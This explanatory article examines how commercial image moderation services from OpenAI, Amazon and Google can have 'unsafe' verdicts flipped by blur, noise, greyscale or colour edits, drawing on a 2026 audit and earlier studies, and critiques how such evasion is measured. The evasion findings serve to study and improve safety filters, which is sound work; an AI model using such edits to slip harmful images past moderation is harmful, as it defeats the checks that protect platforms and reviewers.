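# How small an edit changes an image moderation verdict, and how much it degrades the image

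## How does automated image moderation reach a verdict?

Automated image moderation uses software to decide whether an image breaks a platform's rules. Social networks, marketplaces, dating sites and image generators rely on it because users produce far more pictures than human reviewers could look at, and because looking at the worst of them harms the reviewers. The software gives each image a verdict of safe or unsafe.

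Editing an image can change its verdict. A system may return "unsafe" for a photograph and "safe" for a noisier or blurrier copy of it. This is a serious weakness in a platform's filter if viewers would barely notice the edit, but a minor one if the edit has to ruin the picture. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It audited three commercial moderation services with about 600,000 queries and recorded which verdicts changed.

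A model takes in the image's pixels and outputs a score for each category of harm, such as sexual content, violence or self-harm. The system then labels the image unsafe if any score reaches the threshold for its category. OpenAI gives the example of a single frame from a war film, for which its model returns a violence score above 0.8.

Choosing a threshold means trading one kind of error for another. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, a lower minimum confidence catches more inappropriate content but also flags more harmless content, and a higher one does the reverse. The threshold also determines how much an edit must change an image's score to change the verdict. If the threshold is 0.5 and a certain amount of blur lowers scores by 0.2, an image that scored 0.8 stays unsafe after the blur, while one that scored 0.6 becomes safe.

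Many platforms add human review. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and suggests using them to fill review queues. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Rekognition* describes a service that sends images to reviewers based on a label's confidence score or by random sampling. If an edit removes every label, there is no confidence score to trigger a review, so the image seems more likely to reach a reviewer through random sampling.

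### Types of moderation system

The older design is the task-specific classifier, a fairly small model that does one job. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a classifier as typically having two parts. A feature extractor condenses the image into a list of numbers, and a small component uses those numbers to label the image safe or unsafe. The extractor is often CLIP, a general model that links images with text. Q16, a widely used classifier, compares the numbers from CLIP with two reference points, one for acceptable images and one for objectionable ones, and gives the image the label of the closer point. Most of these classifiers cover only a few kinds of harm.

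The newer design builds on a large multimodal model, which can respond to an image and a written instruction together. Qu and colleagues asked three such models to classify images, and one version of the request included definitions of unsafe content. The models often replied in full sentences, so the team trained another language model to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. A commercial service can make that step unnecessary for its customers by returning scores. OpenAI's moderation model is based on GPT-4o and returns scores calibrated to the likelihood that an image belongs in a category, according to the company's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024).

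Qu and colleagues found that the newer multimodal models detected a wider range of harm than the task-specific classifiers and held up better when the images were perturbed, though an attacker with full access to a model could still defeat it. In their 2026 audit, Alecci and colleagues asked whether services of this kind also withstand simple, ordinary edits.

Perceptual hashing checks uploads against a list of known images, without judging whether they are harmful. The software computes a short fingerprint of each upload, designed so that a resized or recompressed copy of a picture gets nearly the same fingerprint as the original. It reports a match when the upload's fingerprint differs from that of a listed image by less than a set threshold. A looser threshold catches more edited copies but raises more false alarms. A picture that isn't on the list will not match, however harmful it is,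 so platforms also run classifiers. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes the use of a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to find abuse material that may be new.

The general-purpose services are not a substitute for hash matching or these specialised classifiers. AWS says its moderation service does not detect whether an image is illegal, and OpenAI forbids developers from sending known or suspected child abuse material to its general model. Alecci and colleagues tested neither hash matching nor the specialised classifiers, so their results don't apply to either.

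### What the three services return

The audit covered OpenAI omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. Developers send an image to any of these services over the internet and get back a structured response. The responses differ in form, and only OpenAI's includes a ready-made verdict.

OpenAI omni-moderation returns an overall flag, true or false, along with a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Only six categories apply to images: sexual content, violence, graphic violence and three self-harm categories. For the other seven, including hate and harassment, an image sent without text scores 0 by design. Alecci and colleagues used the overall flag as the verdict.

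The audit team submitted 11,605 images from Hateful Memes, a collection in which the harm often lies in the combination of a picture and its caption. They sent each meme as an image alone, and OpenAI's model flagged 1,337 of them. According to the documentation, the model checks images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm, so the flags must have come from those categories. The audit therefore tested whether such flags survive an edit, not whether the service can recognise a hateful meme.

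Amazon Rekognition returns a list of labels from a three-level hierarchy and gives each label a confidence from 0 to 100. By default, it returns only labels with a confidence of 50 or more, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*. Alecci and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if Rekognition returned any label. They do not state the minimum confidence they used, so the threshold was probably 50 but could have been different. Rekognition's labels include alcohol, tobacco, gambling and rude gestures, so an edited image with any one of these labels still counted as unsafe.

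Google Cloud SafeSearch rates images in words instead of numbers. According to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, it gives each of five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) a likelihood from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and leaves the cut-off to the developer. In their audit, Alecci and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if any category they considered was rated "likely" or higher, but they didn't list those categories. In Google's sample response, violence is "likely" and racy content is "possible". If violence was one of the categories considered, the audit would count that image as unsafe, and lowering its violence rating by one step would make it safe.

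| Service | Output for an image | Rule for "unsafe" in the audit | First judged unsafe, of 1,000 pornographic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Overall flag, plus flags and scores (0 to 1) by category | The overall flag is true | 912 |
| Amazon Rekognition | Labels with confidence (0 to 100) | At least one label | 962 |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | Likelihood in words for five categories | "Likely" or "very likely" in a considered category | 985 |

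So two of the three verdicts depend partly on rules the auditors chose. Those rules are reasonable, but a platform that blocked images at "possible", or ignored Amazon's labels for alcohol, would get different verdicts from the same outputs. A binary verdict also treats a fall in confidence from 51 to 49 the same as a fall from 99 to 1, although a platform that sends middling scores to human reviewers might well catch the image that fell to 49.

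The audit does not compare the two designs of classifier, although its title might suggest that it does. OpenAI names the model behind its service, but Alecci and colleagues acknowledge that Amazon and Google disclose too little for outsiders to tell what type of model they use. If Amazon's verdicts prove less stable than OpenAI's under some edit, the cause could be the architecture, the threshold or the training data.

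The providers' documentation shows little change since the audit. OpenAI's current guide describes the same flags and scores. At the end of August 2026, AWS still gave 50 as the default minimum confidence, and the newest entry in Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* was a SafeSearch model update announced in December 2024. The one clear change is that AWS closed its human review service to new customers on 30 July 2026, while existing customers keep access.

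Unchanged documentation is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed, though. OpenAI plans to upgrade its model continuously and warns that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration. Anyone who repeats the audit should record the model version with each result. AWS includes the version in every moderation response, and OpenAI's June 2026 developer note uses a dated model name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26.

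### Kinds of edit

A transformation, in the sense used here, is an edit that someone applies without any knowledge of the moderation model. Alecci and colleagues used seven. Four of them have an adjustable strength, the intensity, written ε:

- Box blur replaces each pixel with the plain average of the square of pixels around it.
- Gaussian blur also averages over the neighbourhood, but gives nearer pixels more weight. For both blurs, ε is the radius.
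- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and ε is the typical size of that amount (its standard deviation).
- Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, turns a random share of the pixels black or white, and ε is the share.

A blur radius is a distance and an impulse-noise intensity is a proportion, so we can't tell from ε alone whether a blurred image is more degraded than a noisy one.

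The remaining three are one-shot transformations, which have no adjustable strength, so each either changes the verdict on a given image or does not. Greyscale removes the colour. Colour inversion produces a photographic negative. The last reorders the red, green and blue channels, which changes the colours but not the shapes.

An optimised perturbation, unlike an ordinary edit, is a pixel change computed to alter a particular model's output. With full access to the model, an attacker can work out how each pixel affects the score and change all the pixels at once to move the score in the desired direction. Without access, attackers usually compute the change on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target, but it often fails when the two models differ in architecture or training data. The audit used no optimised perturbations, only edits that any photo program can make, so its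 results do not show how much more a skilled attacker could achieve.

### Attack success rate

To sum up the effect of a transformation over many images, Alecci and colleagues use the attack success rate: the share of images first judged unsafe that are judged safe after the edit. Write f(x) for the verdict on an image x, and T(x) for the edited copy. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(T)=\frac{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe and } f(T(x))=\text{safe}\}}{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}}$$

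where # stands for the number of images in the set. OpenAI's model, for instance, flagged 912 of the 1,000 pornographic images before any edit. Greyscale had an attack success rate of 4.17% against it, which works out at 38 of the 912.

The denominator includes only images that the service flagged before editing, because a safe verdict on an edited copy can't be credited to the edit if the original was already judged safe. In the audit's sample from UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues' collection of annotated images, OpenAI's model flagged 704 of 3,010 images in the sexual, violence and self-harm categories. Counting every safe verdict as a success would have given a success rate of 76.6% before any image was edited.

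Some of those 2,306 unflagged images were presumably misses and others were harmless, since the collection contains both unsafe and harmless images. Telling them apart would require trustworthy annotations, but people disagree about what is unsafe. UnsafeBench's three annotators reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Alecci and colleagues avoid this dispute by using each service's first verdict as the baseline. They measure a verdict's stability, meaning whether it survives an edit, separately from its accuracy.

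Counting only the images a service flagged before editing is correct for this purpose, but it has drawbacks. A system that flagged every image, edited or not, would be useless, yet its attack success rate would be zero, the best possible score. The measure also ignores harmless images that become "unsafe" after an edit. And each service has its own denominator, so the services are not compared on exactly the same images. This effect should be small in the pornographic sample, because the three services passed only 88, 38 and 15 of the unedited images, so all three must have flagged at least 859 of the same images.

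Some edits, such as added noise, have an adjustable strength. Enough noise will turn any picture into static, and a service that returns "safe" for static has made no mistake. An attack success rate therefore means little without a separate measure of what the edit did to the image. As the strength rises from zero, the verdict changes at one point, a person notices the edit at another, and a person can no longer recognise the harm at a third. The worst case for a platform is a verdict that changes before anyone would notice the edit. If the verdict changes only after the harm has become unrecognisable, the service has hardly failed. Between those two points, the image looks damaged but is still plainly harmful. Alecci and colleagues found by experiment where the verdict changes. They also describe the edited images as recognisable to humans, but they report no test with human viewers, so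 the evidence for the other two points has to come from elsewhere.

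## How is the smallest verdict-changing edit measured?

To find where a verdict changes, a tester edits the same image at a series of rising intensities and records the verdict each time. Alecci and colleagues did this with OpenAI's model, using the 1,000 pornographic images and the four adjustable transformations. For an image x and a transformation T, they define the minimum intensity as

$$\varepsilon^*(x,T)=\min\{\varepsilon : f(x)=\text{unsafe and } f(T_\varepsilon(x))=\text{safe}\}$$

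As before, f is the verdict and T_ε(x) is the copy edited at intensity ε. ε* is the smallest intensity at which an image originally judged unsafe is judged safe. It is undefined for images the service never flagged and for one-shot transformations.

A tester can try only a limited number of values of ε, although the formula seems to allow any value. Alecci and colleagues therefore describe ε* as the smallest *tested* intensity that changes the verdict, so it depends on which intensities they chose to test.

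Because the intensities of different transformations aren't comparable, Alecci and colleagues divided each ε* by the highest intensity they had tested for that transformation. A value of 0.4 means 40% of the way up the tested range, so the result also depends on where that range ends. If they had tested blur up to twice the radius, the normalised value for every image whose verdict had already changed would have halved, even though the service behaved the same way.

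### An invented example

Suppose a tester blurs one image at ten normalised intensities, rising from 0.1 to 1.0 in equal steps, and gets the verdicts below. The numbers are invented.

| Intensity | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |

The minimum intensity is 0.4, the smallest value in the table with a safe verdict, even though the verdict is "unsafe" again at 0.5.

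The verdict was unsafe at 0.3 and safe at 0.4, so it must have changed somewhere between them. If the tester adds 0.35 to the grid and the verdict there is safe, ε* falls to 0.35. Testing more intensities between 0.1 and 0.2 could lower it further, since the verdict might also be safe for a short stretch there. As long as the edit and the service give the same result every time, adding intensities can lower ε* but can't raise it.

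### Success within a fixed budget

A more common way to test robustness is to fix a budget, meaning a limit on how much the image may change, and count how many verdicts change within it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of methods for computing optimised perturbations, write the success rate at a budget ε as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\mathbb{I}(d_x\le\varepsilon)$$

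where 𝒟 is the set of test images, |𝒟| is their number, and d_x is the size of the change that succeeded on image x. The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Putting ε* in place of d_x gives the share of images whose minimum intensity is no higher than ε. Someone who knows every image's ε* can therefore work out this success rate for any budget on the grid. The reverse doesn't hold, because a success rate at one budget leaves open whether the verdicts changed just below the limit or far below it.

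The choice of budget can also decide which system looks best. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, criticised earlier benchmarks for setting budgets arbitrarily. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked image classifiers, all trained to resist optimised perturbations, at ten budgets. Of 20 classifiers for small images, 17 moved by at least five places as the budget varied. All ten classifiers for larger photographs moved by at least two places, under a different measure of distance. A ranking at a single budget can't show that one model resists small changes better while another resists large ones better.

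Alecci and colleagues also used a fixed budget when they compared the three services. They set the limit with MS-SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. For each image, they took the strongest tested edit that scored at least τ, a chosen minimum similarity, and looked only at the verdict on that edit.

This differs slightly from counting the images whose ε* lies within the limit. In the invented example, suppose the floor allows intensities up to 0.5. The verdict at 0.5 is "unsafe", so the audit records a failure, even though the milder edit at 0.4 succeeded. The audit's rates at a fixed similarity may therefore understate how many images had some successful edit within the floor. The size of the gap depends on how often verdicts change back, which Alecci and colleagues don't report.

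### The shortest distance in any direction

The minimum intensity follows one kind of edit, such as an ever stronger blur. Researchers who study optimised perturbations look instead for the smallest change of any kind. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the problem as

$$\text{minimise } D(x,x+\delta)\quad\text{such that } C(x+\delta)=t,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

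where δ is the change to the pixels, D measures its size, C is the classifier and t is the output the attacker wants. The last condition keeps every pixel value in its valid range, so that the result is still an image. For a moderation verdict, t would be "safe". The size is usually a norm, one of several standard ways to measure a list of numbers. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, for instance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

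*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an earlier method, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes a neural network's output. If the boundary between two outputs were flat, the shortest path to it would meet it at a right angle, and one calculation would give the exact distance. A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats it as flat near the current image, takes a step towards it and repeats until the output changes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that this method is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

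These methods give an upper bound on the smallest successful change. If a search finds a successful change of size 3, the minimum is 3 or less, but a better search might find 2. Scionis and colleagues therefore run several methods on each image in their benchmark and keep the smallest distance found. Extra computation can lower that distance but never raise it.

A large measured distance can mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 search methods. They scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result that any of them had found for each image, and none reached 100%. One well-regarded method scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in another software library's version, on the same models and with the same measure of distance. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*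 (2017) removed this doubt for two networks by computing distances that are provably the smallest. These distances could then be used to check Carlini and Wagner's method.

The two kinds of minimum are connected. The blurred copy at ε* is itself one possible change to the image, so the shortest distance in any direction cannot be greater than the size of the change that the blur made:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \;\le\; \|T_{\varepsilon^*}(x)-x\|$$

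Here δ ranges over all changes that change the verdict to safe. A high ε* for blur shows that the verdict withstands blur, but not that it withstands every change of the same size. An optimised perturbation can flip the verdict and be far smaller.

The advantage of ε* is that it takes few queries to measure, one for each of ten intensities of blur. Scionis and colleagues use only methods that need access to a model's inner workings, which the three commercial services don't offer. Other methods work from the output alone but need many queries. Of the four that Maho and colleagues compared, the two that converged fastest took up to 3,000 queries for a single image.

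### Errors in one image's minimum

A recorded ε* can be misleading if the grid is coarse, the verdict changes back, each copy has fresh random noise, or the service gives different answers to the same image.

The error from a coarse grid can be as large as the gap between neighbouring intensities, or larger if the grid skipped an earlier change. In an early test, *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) added impulse noise to photographs in steps of 5 percentage points until Google's image-labelling service returned completely different labels. The average over 100 images was 14.25%. Since each image's labels could have changed anywhere within the final step, the true average could be anywhere from about 9% to 14%. Readers can allow for this error if the tester reports the grid's spacing. Alecci and colleagues' paper doesn't give the spacing,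 though they released their experimental artifacts.

Binary search, the usual way to save queries, is unreliable when a verdict can change back as the edit grows. It tests the middle of the range, discards the half assumed not to contain the answer, and repeats. Cinà and colleagues use a version of it to find the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget method succeeds. It makes sense in that case because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a thorough search that succeeds at one budget will succeed at all larger ones.

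Ordinary edits don't nest in this way, since an image blurred at 0.5 is a different image from one blurred at 0.4. In the invented example, a binary search would try 0.5, find "unsafe", discard everything below and end at 0.6. Testing every intensity on the grid finds 0.4 and also shows that the verdict stays safe only from 0.6 upwards, which is worth reporting separately. A platform worried about deliberate evasion will care more about 0.4, because an uploader needs only one copy to get through.

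Blurring an image at a given radius always gives the same picture, but adding random noise at a given intensity gives a different picture each time, and the service may judge those pictures differently. For noise, ε* therefore depends partly on chance, which biases it downward because ε* is defined as the lowest intensity that succeeds. Suppose every noisy copy has a 10% chance of a safe verdict at any intensity up to 0.3. If the grid has three intensities in that range, the chance of at least one safe verdict is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With thirty intensities, it is 96%. A finer grid, which improves the measurement for blur, would therefore keep lowering the measured minimum for noise.

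A tester can remedy this by keeping one noise pattern per image and strengthening it step by step, which makes the edit repeatable but ties the result to that pattern. Alternatively, the tester can draw many noisy copies at each intensity and report the intensity at which half of them are judged safe. This takes many more queries and measures the effect of typical noise instead of the luckiest draw. Alecci and colleagues don't state whether they fixed the noise pattern or repeated any draws, so their figures for noise may be somewhat low.

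The service may also give different verdicts on the same image. Maho and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark, which can test a model from the outside only if the same input always gives the same output. A commercial service might not meet this condition because of small numerical differences between machines, or because the provider updates the model during an experiment.

An image whose score is almost exactly at the threshold is the most likely to get different verdicts on repeated calls. If the service flags the original and then passes the first edited copy by chance, the tester will record a change at the lowest intensity even though the edit did nothing. To control for this, the tester can also send the unedited image several times. If 2% of the flagged originals come back safe without any edit, then a 2% success rate for a faint blur is no evidence that the blur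 works. Blur involves no randomness, so if the same blurred file gets two different verdicts, the service must be the cause.

### Images that never change

Some images stay unsafe at every tested intensity, so they have no ε*. Alecci and colleagues left these images out of their plot of the distribution of minimum intensities, but reported their number as a share of the 912 images that OpenAI's model had flagged. The counts below are calculated from those shares.

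| Transformation | Changed at least once | Never changed | Where the median of all 912 falls among those that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 784 | 128 (14.04%) | 58th percentile |
| Gaussian blur | 813 | 99 (10.86%) | 56th percentile |
| Impulse noise | 908 | 4 (0.44%) | 50th percentile |
| Gaussian noise | 912 | 0 (0.00%) | 50th percentile |

Statisticians call such cases censored because observation stopped before the event of interest, here a safe verdict, had happened. The test shows only that ε* is greater than the highest intensity tested. Leaving these images out removes the most stable verdicts from the sample, so the median of the remaining images is too low.

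The median can be put right without knowing what would have happened at higher intensities. Rank all 912 images for box blur from the lowest ε* to the highest, with the 128 that never changed at the top, since their values must exceed all the others. The median lies halfway up the ranking, at about the 456th image. Among the 784 that changed, the 456th is at the 58th percentile, because 456/784 is 0.58. The median of the 784 alone is at about the 392nd image, 64 places too low. In general, if a share c of the images never changes, the median of all of them is the quantile

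$$q=\frac{0.5}{1-c}$$

of those that did. For Gaussian blur, c is 0.1086 and q is 0.56. The method works as long as fewer than half the images are censored. Beyond that point the median lies somewhere above the tested range, and a tester can report only that.

The correction matters most for comparisons between edits. Gaussian noise eventually changed every verdict, so its median needs no adjustment, but the uncorrected medians for both blurs omit more than a tenth of the images because their verdicts never changed. Comparing the uncorrected medians makes blur look more effective against the service, relative to noise, than it was. How far a median moves depends on how spread out the values are between the 50th and 58th percentiles. If many verdicts change at about the same intensity, the median may hardly move.

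### Keeping them in with survival analysis

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They handle it with survival analysis, which describes a whole group by the share that has lasted beyond each point in time. *SurvAttack* (2024), which studies attacks on medical prediction models, gives the standard definition of this survival function as the probability that an individual survives past time t. With intensity in place of time, it becomes

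$$S(\varepsilon)=P(\varepsilon^*>\varepsilon)$$

or the share of flagged images that have not yet had a safe verdict by intensity ε. The curve starts at 1 and steps down each time an image changes. For box blur in the audit it would end at 0.14, since 14.04% of the images never changed. The median is the intensity at which the curve first reaches one half, and it comes out right with no further correction, because the unchanged images never left the denominator.

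If every image goes through the same intensities, S(ε) is a simple count. Real tests are often less tidy: calls fail, or the money runs out before the tester has finished with every image. The Kaplan–Meier estimate deals with images that drop out early. It is, as *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (2023) notes, a common way to estimate a survival curve from a sample, and it doesn't assume that the curve has any particular shape. The formula is

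$$\hat S(\varepsilon)=\prod_{\varepsilon_j\le\varepsilon}\left(1-\frac{m_j}{n_j}\right)$$

where n_j is the number of images that are still unsafe and still under test when the tester reaches intensity ε_j, and m_j is the number that turn safe there.

In an invented example with ten images, the verdicts for two change at 0.2, which leaves the curve at 0.8. The calls for two others then fail, so six images remain under test. Two of the six verdicts change at 0.4, and the curve falls to 0.8 × 4/6, or 0.53. One of the remaining four changes at 0.7, and the curve falls to 0.53 × 3/4, or 0.40. The last three never change. The curve first drops below one half at 0.7, so the estimated median is 0.7. A tester who kept only the five images whose verdicts changed would have reported a median of 0.4.

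The estimate assumes that the images that dropped out were no closer to a verdict change than those that stayed. This is plausible when images drop out because a call failed, but much less so when the tester gives up on images that look too damaged, because the images that degrade fastest may also be the ones whose verdicts are about to change.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to language models under sustained pressure in conversation, counting the rounds until a model's answers become inconsistent. Conversations in its high-risk group lasted a median of 4.1 to 4.6 rounds, depending on the statistical model. For the low-risk group, the paper gives values such as "7.8+" and "8.0+", where the plus sign means that many conversations were still consistent when the test ended. An audit of moderation could report a censored median in the same way.

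Benchmarks of optimised perturbations use nearly the same curve under another name. Scionis and colleagues plot the share of images whose distance exceeds ε, which has the form of a survival function. An image that no method can change counts as robust at every budget. Maho and colleagues summarise their version with a "half-distortion", the distortion at which a classifier's accuracy drops to half its starting value. They named it by analogy with radioactive half-life, after finding that accuracy fell roughly exponentially as distortion grew. The equivalent for moderation would be the corrected median, which is the intensity at which half of all flagged images have turned safe.

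The mean of ε* is harder to estimate than the median because it equals the area under the whole survival curve, and for the blurs part of that area lies beyond the strongest edit tested. The area up to that point is a lower limit on the mean, but the rest depends on what would have happened to those 128 or 99 images under heavier blur.

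## How much noise or blur changes a verdict?

Researchers were measuring how noise affects commercial image services as early as 2017, though they began with object labels, not moderation verdicts. Using Google's demonstration website, Hosseini and colleagues increased the impulse noise in each image until the labelling service failed. For 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, this took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for all of them. For 40 portraits, the average was 23.8%.

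Noise counted as defeating the service when it made the labels for an ordinary photograph completely different, or when it made the service miss the face in a portrait. For example, the service first labelled a picture of a gazelle "mammal", "gazelle" and "vertebrate", all at 90% confidence or more. With 10% noise, it returned "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". Because the averages for the two sets measure different tasks, the higher average for portraits doesn't show that portraits in general withstand noise better. Hosseini and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise and described the results as similar, but gave no figures.

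Google's service already rated images for adult and violent content at the time, but Hosseini and colleagues didn't test those ratings. They concluded that an uploader could get inappropriate images past a filter by adding noise. That is plausible, but their numbers may not apply to moderation. A label has to score higher than thousands of others, while a moderation score only has to stay above its threshold, so a picture could lose the label "gazelle" at a noise level that leaves its moderation verdict unchanged.

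Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, sent edited photographs of 100 cats to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. The edits were Gaussian noise, impulse noise, rotation and colour removal, each in four versions. An edit succeeded if the service's top label was anything other than "cat". In their summary, they report success rates of 54% for Amazon, 98% for Google and Clarifai, and 100% for Microsoft. These appear to be the highest rates any of the ordinary edits reached.

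This test is much easier to pass than the one from 2017. Google's top label for the unedited gazelle picture was "mammal", with "gazelle" second. If the correct answer had been "gazelle", the unedited picture would have counted as a success under Goodman and Wei's rule.

Some of their cats were in exactly this position. Microsoft's service gave "cat" as the top label for only 58 of the 100 unedited photographs, against 99 for Amazon and 97 each for Google and Clarifai. Goodman and Wei calculated their rates by counting wrong labels, and they don't mention leaving out the photographs that a service had got wrong to begin with. The rates therefore seem to include those errors. If E is the reported rate, e is the share of wrong labels before editing, and every photograph that started out wrong stayed wrong, then the rate among the photographs first labelled correctly is

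$$\frac{E-e}{1-e}$$

The correction barely affects the highest rates. Amazon's falls from 54% to 53.5%, Google's from 98% to 97.9%, and Microsoft's stays at 100%. It matters much more for milder edits. A reported rate of 50% for Microsoft would mean the edit changed only 8 of 58 correct labels, or 14%.

The difference in criteria may also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. In 2017, Google's labels withstood about 14% impulse noise on average. In 2019, Goodman and Wei used no more than 4% and still reported success rates near 100% against Google. The easier criterion in 2019 is a likelier reason than a decline in the service, and the small size of the 2019 photographs (224 pixels square) may also have contributed. Neither study's figures can be used as the minimum noise needed to change a moderation verdict.

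In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested moderation itself at five cloud providers and reported a success rate of about 100% for ordinary edits as a group. They chose edit strengths that they judged kept the picture clearly visible, so the rate doesn't show how much weaker an edit could have been and still succeeded. They say the providers acknowledged the findings.

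### The 2026 audit

Alecci and colleagues measured the lowest intensity at which a transformation changes a moderation verdict, but only for OpenAI's model, which is free to query, and not for Amazon's or Google's. They used the same 1,000 pornographic images on which they had compared all three services under all seven transformations. Another experiment tested OpenAI's model on other kinds of content. The three experiments together took about 600,000 queries.

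The images were a random sample from LSPD, the Large-Scale Pornographic Dataset, which holds more than 500,000 pornographic and harmless pictures. The team chose the sample size with the usual formula for estimating a share:

$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{2.58^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 665$$

Here z = 2.58 corresponds to 99% confidence, d is a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and p = 0.5 is the cautious choice because it requires the largest sample. The sample was rounded up to 1,000 images. OpenAI's model flagged 912 of these, which is still more than the formula requires and gives a margin of error of at most 4.3 points. This margin applies to proportions measured on similar images in LSPD, but not to the medians or to the mix of images that a real platform receives.

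Noise changed nearly every verdict at some tested intensity, while more than a tenth of the flagged images were still judged unsafe at every strength of blur. For both kinds of noise, the median minimum intensity needed to change a verdict was about 0.4 of the tested range, and this figure needs almost no correction for images whose verdict never changed. Alecci and colleagues don't give the medians for blur in their text, but they single out noise as the kind of edit for which low intensities were enough.

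Some verdicts changed at very low intensities, while others changed only at much higher ones. The median is a poor guide to how much noise a platform can safely tolerate, because half of the verdicts had already changed below it. The intensity at which the first 5% or 10% of verdicts change would be more useful, but the audit's text doesn't give that figure.

One likely cause of the variation is how far each unedited image scored above the threshold. Alecci and colleagues report only the verdicts, but a tester could check this by plotting the minimum intensity that changes each image's verdict against the score OpenAI's model gave the unedited image. If the two rise together, the easily changed verdicts are mostly borderline, and a platform could send those images to human reviewers. If they don't, even a high score offers little protection against noise, which would be much more worrying.

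The total of 600,000 queries also gives a rough idea of how finely the team divided the range. If they used the same number of evenly spaced intensities throughout and sent each edited copy once, editing every image in the audit would allow seven or eight intensities for each adjustable transformation, spaced about 0.13 apart. Editing only the flagged images would allow about 29, spaced about 0.03 apart. A recorded minimum can be too high by as much as one step, so the true median for noise could be noticeably below 0.4 if the spacing was coarse.

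### What 0.4 of the range means

The 0.4 is a fraction of the highest intensity tested, which the paper's text doesn't state for any of the four transformations. For impulse noise, 0.4 would mean that 10% of the pixels had turned black or white if the maximum were 25%, but 40% if it were 100%. Most people would call the first image speckled and the second badly damaged.

The finding that Gaussian noise eventually changed every verdict is also hard to interpret without knowing the maximum noise level. It would be alarming if the picture was still clear at that level, but unsurprising if the noise had turned it into static.

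For the same reason, the ratios can't show whether blur or noise has to do more damage before the verdict changes. Suppose a typical verdict changes at a blur radius of 6, or when noise covers 20% of the pixels. With these invented numbers, the tester's choice of range decides which edit seems to need less:

| Range tested | Ratio for blur | Ratio for noise | Edit that seems to need less |
|---|---|---|---|
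| Blur to radius 10, noise to 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Noise |
| Blur to radius 20, noise to 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 | Blur |

Both rows use the same service and images. Alecci and colleagues don't describe ending each range at the same level of image damage, which could have made the ranges comparable. They also set no similarity floor in this experiment, so a verdict change counted however damaged the image was. They did set a floor when they compared the three services, and those results are more informative about visible damage.

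Even if the maxima were known, blur would be hard to compare across images of different sizes, because the radius is measured in pixels and the same radius hides much more in a small picture than in a large one. Goodman and Wei avoided this problem by giving every photograph the same dimensions. Alecci and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. If they didn't, differences in image size may explain some of the variation between images under blur.

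A comparison with 2017 runs into a different problem. The audit's median for impulse noise would match the old average of 14.25% if the tested range had ended at about 36%, which is possible but unconfirmed. Even then, the two percentages would describe different amounts of damage. In the formula that Hosseini and colleagues give, noise hits each of a pixel's three colour values separately. If the hits are independent, 14.25% noise alters at least one value in

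$$1-(1-0.1425)^3\approx 37\%$$

of the pixels, although many of these keep part of their original colour. Alecci and colleagues describe replacing whole pixels with black or white, so 14.25% noise would alter about 14% of the pixels, but completely.

The ratio can be used to compare results when the transformation and its range stay the same. It can show that one image's verdict withstands more Gaussian noise than another's, or that a new version of a model does better than the old one on the same images. It would also allow a fair comparison between Amazon and Google if someone ran the experiment on both services with the same range.

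### Replications and open models

As of early October 2026, little more than two months after the audit came out, it appears that nobody has published a replication and none of the three providers has replied publicly. OpenAI has also published little that can be compared with the audit's figures. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which OpenAI released in June, before the audit, reports the model's performance on text only and doesn't cover how it handles edited images.

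Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be easier to study because a tester could record the score at every intensity without paying for queries or worrying about unannounced updates. Alecci and colleagues name two such moderation models, LLaVAGuard and ShieldGemma 2, as targets for future work. Other researchers have tested open classifiers under noise but didn't look for the minimum intensity that changes a verdict.

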